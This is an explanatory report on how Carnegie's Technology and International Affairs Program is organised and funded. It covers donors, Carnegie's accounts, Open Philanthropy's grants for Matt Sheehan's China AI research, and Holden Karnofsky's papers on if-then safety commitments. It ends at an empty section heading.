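# Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program: its funding and its place within the Carnegie Endowment

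## What is the program, and where does it sit within Carnegie?

The Technology and International Affairs Program is a research unit of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Carnegie), a think tank in Washington. About a dozen people work in it, studying artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the information environment (how people produce, spread and take in information). They write papers and bring rival parties together for private talks. The program is not a legal entity, so donors who want to support it have to give to Carnegie. Carnegie publishes no separate budget for the program, so the question of who pays for it starts with who funds Carnegie.

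### The institution and its namesakes

Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million in 1910 to create an institution that would "hasten the abolition of war", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Our Story*. It now has over 200 experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who We Are*. They work in Washington, California, Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and Singapore, where Carnegie China has its office. The Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* lists 13 research programs and initiatives. About half cover a region, such as Africa or South Asia, and most of the others cover a subject, such as nuclear policy or climate. The Technology and International Affairs Program is in the second group, so its scholars often encounter colleagues who cover the same technology in one region.

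Carnegie is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, like charities, universities and most think tanks. It has no 501(c)(4) arm, which some nonprofits set up so that they can lobby more freely. Carnegie does not take institutional positions on policy. A paper from the program presents its authors' views, and a colleague elsewhere in Carnegie is free to publish the opposite.

Andrew Carnegie gave his name to many institutions, which makes them easy to confuse. Carnegie Corporation of New York, founded in 1911, is a separate foundation that makes grants, including some large ones to the Carnegie Endowment. *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?* (Ford, 2026), an article for that foundation, counts the Endowment among more than 20 institutions that he had already established by 1911. Since 9 June 2026, the foundation has operated as the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. *Carnegie Corporation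 of New York Changes Its Name* (Ford, 2026) attributes the change partly to confusion over the old name. The legal entity keeps the old name (Andrew Carnegie Foundation, *Information for Media*), and donor lists from before the change also use it.

The Carnegie Endowment is an institution that also has an endowment fund, the invested money whose yearly payout helps to run it. That payout was $17.3 million in fiscal year 2024 (July 2023 to June 2024), according to the accounts in the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). A grant "to the Carnegie Endowment" normally goes to the institution to spend on its work, and is added to the endowment fund only if the donor asks for that.

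### From cyber policy to four subjects

The program grew out of work on cyber conflict. In October 2015 Carnegie hired Tim Maurer from the think tank New America to help lead a new project on norms for offensive cyber operations, meaning the limits states might accept when they hack one another. Maurer was to work with George Perkovich, a vice president for studies, and Ariel Levite, a nonresident senior associate, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015).

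The program dates from 2017. On 17 July of that year, Carnegie announced its first director, Katherine Charlet, who had spent a decade at the Defense Department and the White House, most recently as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Under Charlet and Perkovich, the program would continue the Cyber Policy Initiative, which Levite and Maurer directed together, and start new initiatives on AI and biotechnology, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). William Burns, then Carnegie's president, called it "one of our most important new initiatives". The announcement doesn't credit the idea to any one person, so it is safest to say that Carnegie founded the program under Burns, with Perkovich as the senior researcher in charge and Charlet as the first director.

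The newer program did not absorb the older initiative immediately. The Carnegie Endowment's undated donor list, *Technology and International Affairs Program*, names the funders of both together.

Cyber policy is now one of the program's four subjects. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*, staff chose these subjects because they consider them central to world affairs, open to influence now and lacking good independent analysis. Three of the six research areas on the program's home page, the Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs*, concern AI: its bearing on geopolitics and security, its use in low- and middle-income economies, and the building of institutions to govern it. Biotechnology, the information environment, and cyber and digital policy have one area each. This list is weak evidence of how the program divides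 its money and staff time, but the staff biographies also suggest that AI gets the largest share. Sam Winter-Levy and Scott Singer work on the geopolitics of AI, Anton Leicht on its political economy and Teddy Tawil on its economics, while biotechnology has a single visiting scholar, Lucas Fluegel.

Charlet has since left Carnegie, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Katherine Charlet*. By 2022 the director was Marjory Blumenthal, whose background was more in science policy than in defense. Before Carnegie, Blumenthal had worked at the research organization RAND and, earlier, run the staff of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal*. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now share the job. In 2024 Bateman and Dean Jackson published a report that drew on hundreds of empirical studies to assess which countermeasures against disinformation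 work.

The program's staff page lists 17 people, including three labeled "former", the vice president who supervises several programs, and Jane Munga, a fellow of the Africa Program. Without those five, the program has 12 people, three of whom are visiting scholars or researchers, among them Alejandro Mayorkas, the former Secretary of Homeland Security. Another eight current nonresident scholars, including Jonathan Zittrain and Seth Lazar, are affiliated with the program but work elsewhere. The program therefore accounts for roughly a twentieth to a tenth of Carnegie's 200-odd experts, depending on who counts as an expert. Its share of junior fellows is similar, with one of the 16 recent graduates in the 2024–2025 class working for the program.

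### Who answers to whom

The co-directors work under a vice president for studies, who supervises a group of Carnegie's research programs. For most of the program's history, that vice president was Perkovich, who helped start the cyber project in 2015 and was still overseeing the program when Carnegie published its annual report for 2024. Perkovich also oversaw the Nuclear Policy Program and held a chair there that the Japanese government endowed with $7 million.

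Corey Hinderstein joined Carnegie in February 2025 to take over technology and nuclear policy, among other subjects. Hinderstein had been a senior nuclear nonproliferation official in the US government, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former US Nuclear Arms Control Official Joins Carnegie* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *Senior Leadership* lists Hinderstein's full responsibilities as the technology program, nuclear policy, and the climate and sustainability program. Hinderstein's research is mainly on nuclear strategy and security and on strategically important emerging technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Corey Hinderstein*.

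So the program has had a nuclear specialist above it from the start. This is unsurprising, since Carnegie has to divide 13 programs among a handful of vice presidents, and cyber and nuclear weapons raise some of the same questions about escalation. The staff overlap as well. Levite, who co-directed the cyber initiative, led a project that in 2024 won commitments from seven large cloud providers to adopt a common resilience framework. That same year, he wrote on Iran's nuclear program with a co-director of the Nuclear Policy Program. Still, the program has to share its senior advocate within Carnegie with two other programs that also need money.

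The president ranks above the vice presidents. Avril Haines now holds the post, having succeeded Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in 2026. There may be a level in between. In 2024 Dan Baer was senior vice president for policy research, and the published titles don't make clear whether the vice presidents for studies reported to Baer. The board of trustees appoints the president, as it said it would in the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Board of Trustees to Appoint New President* (2026). Jane Hartley chairs the board, which includes business and finance leaders, former diplomats and philanthropists. Many board members are also donors.

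### AI work outside the program

A good part of Carnegie's AI work is done outside the program. The 2024 annual report lists AI projects in at least five other units, though the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Reports* now include a newer one for 2025.

The Asia Program is probably the most important of these. Its scholars kept up back-channel talks between Chinese and American AI experts during 2024. It had also added four specialists in technology regulation or innovation over the previous five years, including Matt Sheehan on China and Elina Noor on Southeast Asia. Researchers at Carnegie India compared models for national AI regulation and worked with officials and companies on recommendations for India's AI industry. Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe published a paper on the European Union's AI strategy. Carnegie California ran workshops for state officials from California, Colorado,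 Maryland and Utah on issues such as bias, misinformation and the use of AI in public services. Munga, of the Africa Program, spoke on the future of AI in Africa at the program's first annual forum.

A sixth program is the Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program. Steve Feldstein, a senior fellow there, studies how governments use AI for repression, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Steve Feldstein*.

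These units mostly sit under other vice presidents. Evan Feigenbaum oversees the work on East and South Asia, including the offices in New Delhi and Singapore. Frances Brown oversees Africa, democracy and Carnegie California, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Frances Z. Brown*. A project on AI in African public services and a project on AI and nuclear escalation could therefore report to the president through different vice presidents, with different people raising the money.

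Carnegie's programs overlap, though, and sometimes work together. In September 2024, during the United Nations' Summit of the Future, the Africa Program and the Technology and International Affairs Program co-hosted an African AI Governance Roundtable. The World Bank, South Korea, Rwanda and the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy were partners, and Cuéllar moderated. The participants discussed how African countries could build national frameworks for governing AI and where richer and poorer countries might cooperate. The technology program's staff page also lists Munga under an Africa Program title, another sign of this partnership. Singer also co-directs a China AI Initiative, whose subject overlaps with the Asia Program's work.

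Some of the most prominent projects are hard to attribute to any one unit. In 2024 Carnegie convened companies and civil society groups to debate the risks of releasing AI models openly, and the talks led to a joint paper. Its scholars also worked on a permanent home at the UN for the international scientific assessment of AI risk that Britain had led. The Carnegie Endowment credited both projects to Carnegie or "Carnegie scholars" without naming a program.

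### Why money for AI is not always money for the program

Donors give to Carnegie on different terms, which determine how it can use the money. Carnegie can use a restricted gift only for a stated purpose, program or period. General support goes to the institution and isn't tied to any program or project. Carnegie invests gifts to its endowment fund, and only the payout enters the budget. Donors can restrict these gifts too, as Japan did when it endowed a chair in nuclear policy. The categories overlap a little, since a three-year pledge of general support can be used for any purpose but is restricted to that period.

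Donors can restrict their funding to a particular subject or unit, but they are not supposed to determine the findings. Carnegie's funding policy bars them from approving drafts, picking participants or influencing recommendations.

Carnegie's donor list for fiscal year 2024 puts supporters of AI work in several places, so not all of their gifts count as income of the Technology and International Affairs Program. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave $1 million for AI work, is listed as a donor to the program. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, paid for an AI dialogue between the United States and China and is listed under the Asia Program. The Rockefeller Foundation supported a high-level discussion on AI at its Bellagio Center in Italy but is listed as a general donor. Carnegie may have recorded the event elsewhere, or the foundation's cash may have been for something different.

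Funders' records do not always show which Carnegie unit a grant supports. In 2025 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave Carnegie $200,000 to research the benefits and risks of AI for democracy, but the entry in the foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* does not name a unit. The purpose would suit Feldstein's program at least as well as Bateman and Nelson's.

An earlier Packard grant is harder to explain. In 2023 the foundation awarded Carnegie $1,125,000 over three years for general support and core support of its nuclear policy, democracy and global order programs. Carnegie's donor list for fiscal year 2024 shows Packard giving at least $1 million to the democracy and global order programs, general funds, and the Technology and International Affairs Program, but doesn't mention nuclear policy. The two lists alone don't show whether there was another grant, Carnegie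 moved some money with the foundation's agreement, or someone entered the wrong program.

General support and the payout from Carnegie's endowment can also fund the program, even if no donor gave money for AI, by covering costs such as a director's salary, rent or a share of Hinderstein's time. Carnegie does not publish how it divides that money among its programs, so the gifts that name the program are only the visible part of its income.

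## Who pays for the program's work?

Foundations pay for most of the program's work, as far as Carnegie's donor lists show. Technology companies, wealthy individuals and governments add smaller sums. The lists give ranges instead of exact amounts, so any total for the program is an estimate. Carnegie's accounts give more exact figures, which help explain why the program needs its own donors.

### Carnegie's accounts

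The Carnegie Endowment spent $49.9 million on its operations in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report* (2024). Donors gave or pledged $54.6 million that year, and the endowment fund paid out $17.3 million. Rental income and other small items brought operating revenue to $74.3 million.

Carnegie was not free to spend most of that $24.4 million surplus. Nonprofits generally record a multiyear pledge in full in the year the donor makes it, and $22.3 million of the surplus was restricted money that Carnegie had not yet used.

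Donors placed restrictions on $51.4 million (94 percent) of the contributions. That figure includes gifts to the endowment fund and general support for a fixed period, so the amount for particular projects was smaller. But only $3.2 million came with no restrictions, which is very little for an institution of this size.

Carnegie used $46.4 million of restricted money during the year. If that amount includes the whole endowment payout, as the layout of the accounts suggests, restricted gifts covered nearly three-fifths of the year's spending and the endowment about a third.

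A new project in the program therefore usually needs a donor. The payout is large, but it has to help support 13 programs, several overseas centers and a central administration. If the co-directors want to hire a researcher on AI and employment, for example, their surest route is to find a foundation that already wants such research, though the job may then last only as long as the grant.

The figures for fiscal year 2025 come from Carnegie's Form 990, the annual return US nonprofits file. Cuéllar signed the filing in November 2025, and Civic Intelligence's website about nonprofits reproduces it on the page *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*.

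| $ million | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 54.6 | 29.1 |
| Payout from the endowment fund | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Operating revenue | 74.3 | 49.7 |
| Operating expenses | 49.9 | 53.7 |

Contributions fell by almost half from 2024 to 2025, but 2024 was unusually high. They had been $33.0 million in fiscal year 2023, according to ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, a database of tax filings. In October 2023 Carnegie launched a campaign that raised $27 million, including a $10 million pledge from the chair of its board. Cash receipts were steadier than pledges, at roughly $48 million in 2024 and $40 million in 2025 after adjusting contributions for the change in unpaid pledges.

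Carnegie's revenue for fiscal year 2025 was $57.6 million on its tax form and $49.7 million in its operating accounts. Both figures are legitimate. The tax form includes the $25.9 million that Carnegie's investments earned during the year, while the operating accounts include only the $18.0 million payout from them. Replacing the earnings with the payout, and adding $68,400 that appears to be donated goods or services, converts the first figure into the second to within a few dollars. The same method reproduces the $74.3 million in the 2024 accounts. The operating figure is the better guide to what Carnegie could spend, since the rest of the investment earnings stay in the fund.

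By that measure, Carnegie spent about $4 million more than it took in during fiscal year 2025. The shortfall is less worrying than it sounds, because Carnegie was partly spending gifts it had recorded earlier. Its endowment fund also grew, to $409 million.

### What the program spends

Carnegie reports the program's spending to the tax authorities after each year ends. The program spent $2,362,864 in fiscal year 2025, according to Civic Intelligence. That is about 5 percent of Carnegie's spending on programs and their supporting services, which is at the low end of the range for the program's share of Carnegie's experts. The American Statecraft Program and the Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program each spent slightly more, and Carnegie spent over twice as much on its Middle East work.

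The $2.4 million excludes much of the cost of running the program. Carnegie reports communications ($3.6 million), information technology ($2.2 million) and the president's office ($1.3 million) on separate lines, and it also reports management and fundraising separately. Dividing all these costs among the programs in proportion to their spending would bring the technology program's cost to about $3.5 million a year. This figure is rough because Carnegie may well divide the costs differently.

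### The donors of fiscal year 2024

Carnegie's donor list for fiscal year 2024 counts cash received, not pledges. It groups donors by gift size and lists the programs each supported. Ten donors appear under the Technology and International Affairs Program alone.

| Size of gift | Donors to the program alone |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 to $1,999,999 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; Tides Foundation |
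| $250,000 to $549,999 | Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Tom Crowley; Princeton University |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Omidyar Network; OpenAI; Paul H. Klingenstein and Kathleen R. Bole Family Fund |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | Global Affairs Canada; Royal United Services Institute |

The bands add up to between $3.1 million and $6.6 million. The Carnegie Endowment describes the McGovern gift elsewhere in the same report as $1 million. If all of that arrived during the fiscal year and McGovern gave nothing else, the upper end drops to $5.6 million.

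The McGovern and Tides foundations probably supplied more than half of this money. Carnegie credits both with supporting its work on the global policy implications of AI, so the program's two largest gifts were for AI. Losing either donor would hurt the program, because a gift of $1 million equals about two-fifths of what it spent directly in the following year.

Some of the listed funders probably passed on money from other sources. Tides manages and distributes money for other donors, whom Carnegie's list does not identify. Princeton's contribution was for the Information Environment Project, which Alicia Wanless directs. Princeton and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, may have been passing on Carnegie's share of a joint grant, since such institutions rarely make grants to think tanks out of their own funds.

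Another four donors gave to both the program and other parts of Carnegie, and the list doesn't show how much went to each. The Ford Foundation gave at least $2 million across five units. The Hewlett Foundation, whose board Cuéllar has chaired, gave between $1 million and $2 million to the program, two other programs and general funds. The Packard Foundation gave an amount in the same range, also split four ways.

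Google's contribution to the program is easier to estimate. The company gave a combined $550,000 to $999,999 to the program and the Corporate Circle, a category of general corporate support. Every donor listed only under the Corporate Circle, including NVIDIA, JPMorgan Chase and Shell, gave less than $100,000. If Google also gave the Corporate Circle less than $100,000, the program received more than $450,000 from Google, well over what OpenAI gave.

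These estimates don't show the program's yearly budget, because a foundation may pay for three years of work at once, and the program may spend money in 2024 that arrived in 2022. The ten-donor estimate leaves out whatever the program received from the four shared donors, general support and the endowment payout. It may also include overhead, if Carnegie keeps part of each grant for rent and administration. The program's direct spending in fiscal year 2025 was below even the lowest estimate of its donors' gifts in 2024, which is normal for a program funded by a few large grants.

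### The program's older donors

The program's own donor list names 34 funders but gives no dates or amounts. It is cumulative, so it includes a company that gave once alongside foundations that gave repeatedly. The list seems fairly old because it uses the names Facebook and Twitter, though Facebook's parent company became Meta in 2021 and Twitter became X in 2023. Of the ten donors in the table above, only the Gates Foundation and Omidyar Network are on the list.

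The program's donor list adds mostly corporate and government money. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the corporate donors include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Cisco, Mozilla and the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, as well as Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Standard Chartered. The program now works mainly on AI, but the list also covers the older Cyber Policy Initiative, and banks have obvious reasons to care about cyberattacks. The government donors include the foreign ministries of Australia, Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Open Philanthropy is also on the list.

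The two lists suggest that the program's funding has shifted from companies and foreign ministries toward large foundations. The evidence is weak because the older list may cover many years and a single year can be unrepresentative.

Some of the same companies still gave to Carnegie in fiscal year 2024, but to other units. Carnegie India received money from the Indian subsidiaries of Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Amazon, Salesforce, LinkedIn, Qualcomm and SAP. Amazon Web Services' Japanese arm supported the Asia Program, and Intel's Chinese subsidiary supported Carnegie China. Each of these gifts was under $100,000. NVIDIA also gave less than $100,000, through the Corporate Circle. The program's scholars work on the geopolitics of AI, where the rules on selling NVIDIA's chips to China are one of the main disputes.

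### Can the program be independent of its donors?

The program takes money from companies whose products it studies, including OpenAI and Google, which supported it in fiscal year 2024. Both companies had a commercial interest in the debate over openly released AI models, on which Carnegie convened talks in 2024. The program says that Carnegie's more than 100 years of independence insulate it from "industry and government capture."

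Carnegie's rules keep donors out of the research itself and prohibit gifts that come with an expectation of something in return, including anything that looks like payment for a service. The rule against payment for services can be partly checked against Carnegie's reported revenue. In fiscal year 2025, Carnegie reported no revenue from services for the program, but some for Europe and for Carnegie California.

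These rules address the crudest kind of influence, in which a company pays for a conclusion, but not who chooses the research question. A company can offer to fund research on how AI might help farmers in poor countries, and never offer to fund research on whether AI companies are too powerful. Even if the scholars write freely about the farmers and no one breaks a rule, the program ends up with more research on the first subject than on the second. Foundations can influence the program in the same way, and in 2024 they had more money to do so.

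It would be hard to prove that this has happened. AI is one of the program's four subjects, but it seems to have the most staff, and the two largest gifts made specifically to the program in 2024 were for AI. Donors may have pulled the program toward AI, or the program and its donors may both have noticed that AI was becoming more important. The second explanation is plausible, since the program had planned an AI initiative from its founding in 2017.

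The rules also can't stop scholars from wanting their grants renewed. A scholar whose salary depends on a donor knows who that donor is and may soften a criticism without being asked. The distinction between Carnegie and the program matters most here. Carnegie has a $409 million endowment fund and can withstand losing a donor who is angry with it. The program began in 2017 and depends on a few restricted gifts, so Carnegie's century of independence protects it less than the wording on its website implies.

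OpenAI's gift was at most 8 percent of the money from the ten donors in 2024. If Google gave the program at least $450,000, the two companies together supplied between a tenth and three-tenths of the total from those ten donors and Google. Any money from Ford, Hewlett and Packard would lower that share. The program would notice the loss of this money, but the share is too small to make it dependent on the industry.

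The program also needs companies' cooperation. Levite's cloud project depended on large cloud providers agreeing to adopt a common framework. The three biggest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, have all given to the program. A researcher who runs private talks with companies has reason to stay on good terms with them even if they give nothing, and a donor policy does not address that incentive.

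Outside jobs are another gap. Bob Kolasky, a nonresident scholar who works on risks to infrastructure, is a senior vice president at Exiger, where he develops risk management products for the same field. Carnegie's separate conflict-of-interest rules require managers to disclose their outside affiliations and two senior executives to review every employee's disclosure form. It is less clear how far these rules apply to nonresident scholars, who work mainly for other employers.

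Carnegie's donor list shows that OpenAI gave the program between $100,000 and $249,999, but not which project the money was for. Carnegie says it may acknowledge a project's donors in publications "as appropriate", but its policy does not require it to. A reader of a paper on AI regulation might therefore have to check the donor list to learn that an AI company supports the program, and might still not know whether the company paid for that paper.

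Think tanks often take such money. Brookings received between $500,000 and $999,999 from Amazon in its 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Honor Roll* (2026). The Atlantic Council received an amount in the same range from Amazon Web Services in 2025, according to its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026). These gifts went to whole institutions, so they are little evidence of the pressure on any one program.

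### Which governments may give?

Carnegie is stricter about governments, accepting money only from liberal democracies with "aligned interests". It decides which countries qualify using outside sources such as the *Economist* and Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political freedom. The rule appears in the 2024 annual report but not in the funding policy on Carnegie's website. It would seem to exclude gifts like the more than $1 million that the embassy of the United Arab Emirates gave the Atlantic Council in 2025.

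Singapore is a harder case. Its Cyber Security Agency is a government body, and Freedom House has long rated the country "partly free". The Economist Intelligence Unit has classed Singapore as a "flawed democracy", but it has put the United States in the same category. Singapore could therefore qualify under one source but not the other. It doesn't fit well with the ordinary meaning of "liberal democracy", which includes strong protection for the press and the opposition. The donor list is undated, so the gift may be older than the rule and doesn't prove that Carnegie broke its own policy.

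India's government is in the same position as Singapore's. Its foreign ministry gave Carnegie India between $25,000 and $99,999 in fiscal year 2024, and Freedom House has rated India "partly free" since 2021. Carnegie's rule evidently leaves room for judgment, and "aligned interests" may matter as much in practice as "liberal".

The technology program received little government money in 2024. Its only government donor was Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, which gave less than $100,000. Governments gave far more to other parts of Carnegie. US European Command, for example, gave between $250,000 and $549,999 to the Russia and Eurasia Program.

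### Outside ratings

Carnegie displays a four-star rating from Charity Navigator, which assesses American charities, and a "Platinum Transparency 2025" badge. Both reflect well on its finances, management and willingness to publish information, but neither involves checking whether a think tank's research favors its donors.

Carnegie rarely allows donors to remain anonymous, and only with its board's approval. It says it knows and vets all of them. Its 2024 donor list includes an anonymous family foundation that gave $5,000. The Brookings Institution, by comparison, lists an anonymous donor in its top band, for gifts of $2 million and above.

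## What did Open Philanthropy's grants pay for?

Open Philanthropy's two AI governance grants, which total $1,041,449, supported research led by Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry and how the Chinese government regulates it. Sheehan belongs to Carnegie's Asia Program, and the larger grant almost certainly went there, so the Technology and International Affairs Program may have received little or none of this money.

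### The funder and its grants

Open Philanthropy researches where donors could do the most good and then recommends grants. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, lists the recommended grants among its own, so the same grant can appear on two websites. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Moskovitz and Tuna founded Open Philanthropy with Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

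In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for Sheehan's research on international AI governance. In April 2025 it recommended another $443,732 over two years. According to Good Ventures, the purpose this time included research on "frontier AI companies", which build the most capable models. Carnegie won the 2025 grant through a request for proposals, in which a funder announces the subjects it wants to support and organizations apply. Carnegie therefore presumably designed the project to fit a subject the funder had chosen.

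Open Philanthropy files both grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It probably includes a study of Chinese regulation because an international agreement to limit dangerous AI wouldn't achieve much without China, which has some of the world's leading AI developers, and because negotiators would need to know what Beijing might accept. *Request for Proposals*, a later call from Coefficient Giving with a January 2026 deadline, listed international coordination among the ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The April 2025 grant appears to be the funder's latest for AI work at Carnegie, and its two years should end around April 2027.

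The 2022 grant came to about $299,000 a year and the 2025 grant to about $222,000. Carnegie spends about $50 million a year, so the larger grant covered about 0.6 percent of its budget. Both grants were still substantial for a single research project, and the larger one could plausibly pay for a senior researcher, an assistant and some travel. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the program nearly as much in one gift as Open Philanthropy gave Sheehan's project in two.

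### What Sheehan's project produced

Sheehan's best-known work from the period of the 2022 grant is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, published in July 2023. China had begun to regulate algorithms and chatbots earlier than most countries, and the paper explained what the country's rules required and what other regulators could learn from them. Chinese regulators published interim AI rules that same month. The paper was the first of three planned reports on how the Chinese government writes such rules, according to The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023). Sheehan's *About Matt* page lists *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, which investigates how China became a pioneer in regulating AI, among Sheehan's favorite work.

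Later publications deal more directly with the risks that interest Open Philanthropy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, August 2024) argued that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, July 2025) described a cycle in Chinese policy since 2017. The leadership wants both control over AI and economic growth from it, and the balance between them depends on how strong leaders believe China's technology and economy are.

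In July, Sheehan (2026) wrote about AI safety in US-China relations. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang found that, apart from official pushback, people in Chinese technology and policy circles were skeptical of calls to slow AI development but did not reject the idea, much like their American counterparts.

Not every publication can be matched to a grant. The 2023 paper falls within the two years of the first grant and the 2025 paper within those of the second, but the August 2024 article falls between the two periods. Either the first grant lasted longer than planned or Carnegie paid for Sheehan's work from other money. Most of the project's prominent work is about China, and it is harder to tell what work on frontier AI companies the 2025 grant has paid for.

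### Which Carnegie program received the money?

The program's own donor list names Open Philanthropy, but Carnegie's older accounts suggest that the two grants were not both income for the program. The Carnegie Endowment's annual report for 2022 lists the "Open Philanthropy Project", an earlier form of the funder's name, only under the Asia Program, with a gift of between $550,000 and $999,999.

The March 2022 grant fits that entry well. The list counts cash received by the end of June 2022, and half of the two-year sum would have put Open Philanthropy in a lower band, so it seems to have paid all or nearly all of the grant within about three months.

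The same annual report describes a large grant to the Asia Program from "a major U.S. foundation" for research on AI in China, the direction of Chinese technology policy, and technology's effects on the country's politics and economy. Carnegie's staff biography *Matt Sheehan* describes Sheehan's research in almost the same words. Carnegie doesn't name the foundation, but the similarity makes it very likely that it was Open Philanthropy.

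Early payment also explains why Open Philanthropy is missing from Carnegie's donor list for fiscal year 2024. The first grant arrived before that year began, and Open Philanthropy awarded the second after the year ended.

This doesn't explain why the program lists Open Philanthropy as a donor. The list has no dates, so it may refer to an older gift. It may also refer to a grant unrelated to AI. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie $322,000 for a project called "Alternative Proteins for Security", according to Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records. Alternative proteins are substitutes for meat and other animal products, and biotechnology is one of the program's subjects. Or Carnegie may have listed Sheehan's funder under both programs because their scholars work together.

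It is harder to tell which Carnegie program the 2025 grant funded, because Good Ventures names Sheehan but no program. Sheehan now co-directs the China AI Initiative with Scott Singer, who belongs to the technology program, and Carnegie lists the initiative under both the technology and Asia programs. Carnegie filed a June paper on frontier AI risks in China (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) under the technology program, but it files much of Sheehan's work under Asia.

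Some of the $443,732 may therefore have paid for Singer's time or for research assistants in the technology program. The full amount would equal about 9 percent of the program's yearly direct spending, but the program probably received much less, because the grant is for a project led by a scholar from the Asia Program.

### Karnofsky's time at Carnegie

Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, was its co-chief executive when it recommended the 2022 grant. On 29 April 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. He explained why in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024).

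Karnofsky was no longer much involved in grantmaking, but people were confused about this, and he wanted to get away from the power that comes with giving out money. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, and thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were less ambiguous. He still planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a while.

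Karnofsky chose Carnegie partly because it was outside his usual network. Most of his contacts already worried about AI risk, and he wanted to reach people who knew more about international affairs. He also praised Cuéllar for taking the biggest risks from AI seriously and mentioned Sheehan's work on China, which he called "an especially crucial topic". Karnofsky joined Carnegie California, so his post, like the first grant, was outside the technology program.

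His main subject there was the if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, September 2024) takes the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that even a determined user couldn't get that advice from the model, and that terrorists had very little chance of stealing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it.

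Karnofsky presented this as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models soon would get protections soon, and those who never expect them would agree to little more than tests.

However, the tests are difficult to design. The ideal experiment would ask novices to produce a real weapon with a model's help, but no one could responsibly run it. Karnofsky suggested safer substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless pathogen. Researchers could also have a human expert play the AI in a chat to find out where novices need the most help. Most tests at the time just asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A poor score suggests a model would be a bad adviser, but a good score is weaker evidence that it would be a good one, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the whole process.

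In December 2024 Karnofsky (2024) followed this with *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, on the capabilities that might trigger such commitments. A week later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that AI companies should act before the science is settled. Risk management in older industries took decades to mature, but he wanted AI companies to publish rough safety policies early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics focus less on the policies' lack of rigor and more on how often companies revise them. Governments could require companies to have such policies, and perhaps outside audits, while leaving the details to the companies.

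This advice suited the companies fairly well, including Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy was an example in both articles. Karnofsky had also helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and had privately encouraged companies to adopt them, so he was not a neutral judge of how well they worked. Carnegie disclosed Karnofsky's marriage and his financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI in both the December article and its biography of him, *Holden Karnofsky*.

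Readers had raised the conflict as soon as Karnofsky announced the move. One commenter found it more alarming in someone who influenced national policy than in a grantmaker, and guessed that few people would lose more money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that the conflict was significant and wasn't going away. Amodei had no immediate plan to sell all of her shares, which carried important voting rights, and he said that selling them would not make him impartial about a company his wife ran. He said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported would probably lower the value of the shares, if they affected it at all. He also thought voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulation should end up stricter than the companies' own rules.

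In January 2025, less than nine months after joining Carnegie, Karnofsky moved to Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman reported that his work there included the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* also describes this as his role. The move makes the disclosure more important for anyone who reads his Carnegie papers now, though it doesn't show that he wrote them with a job in mind.

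Open Philanthropy awarded the first AI grant two years before he arrived at Carnegie and the second about three months after he joined Anthropic, so neither came while he was at Carnegie. There is no sign that he brought money with him or had a part in the 2025 award.

### Does one funder have too much influence?

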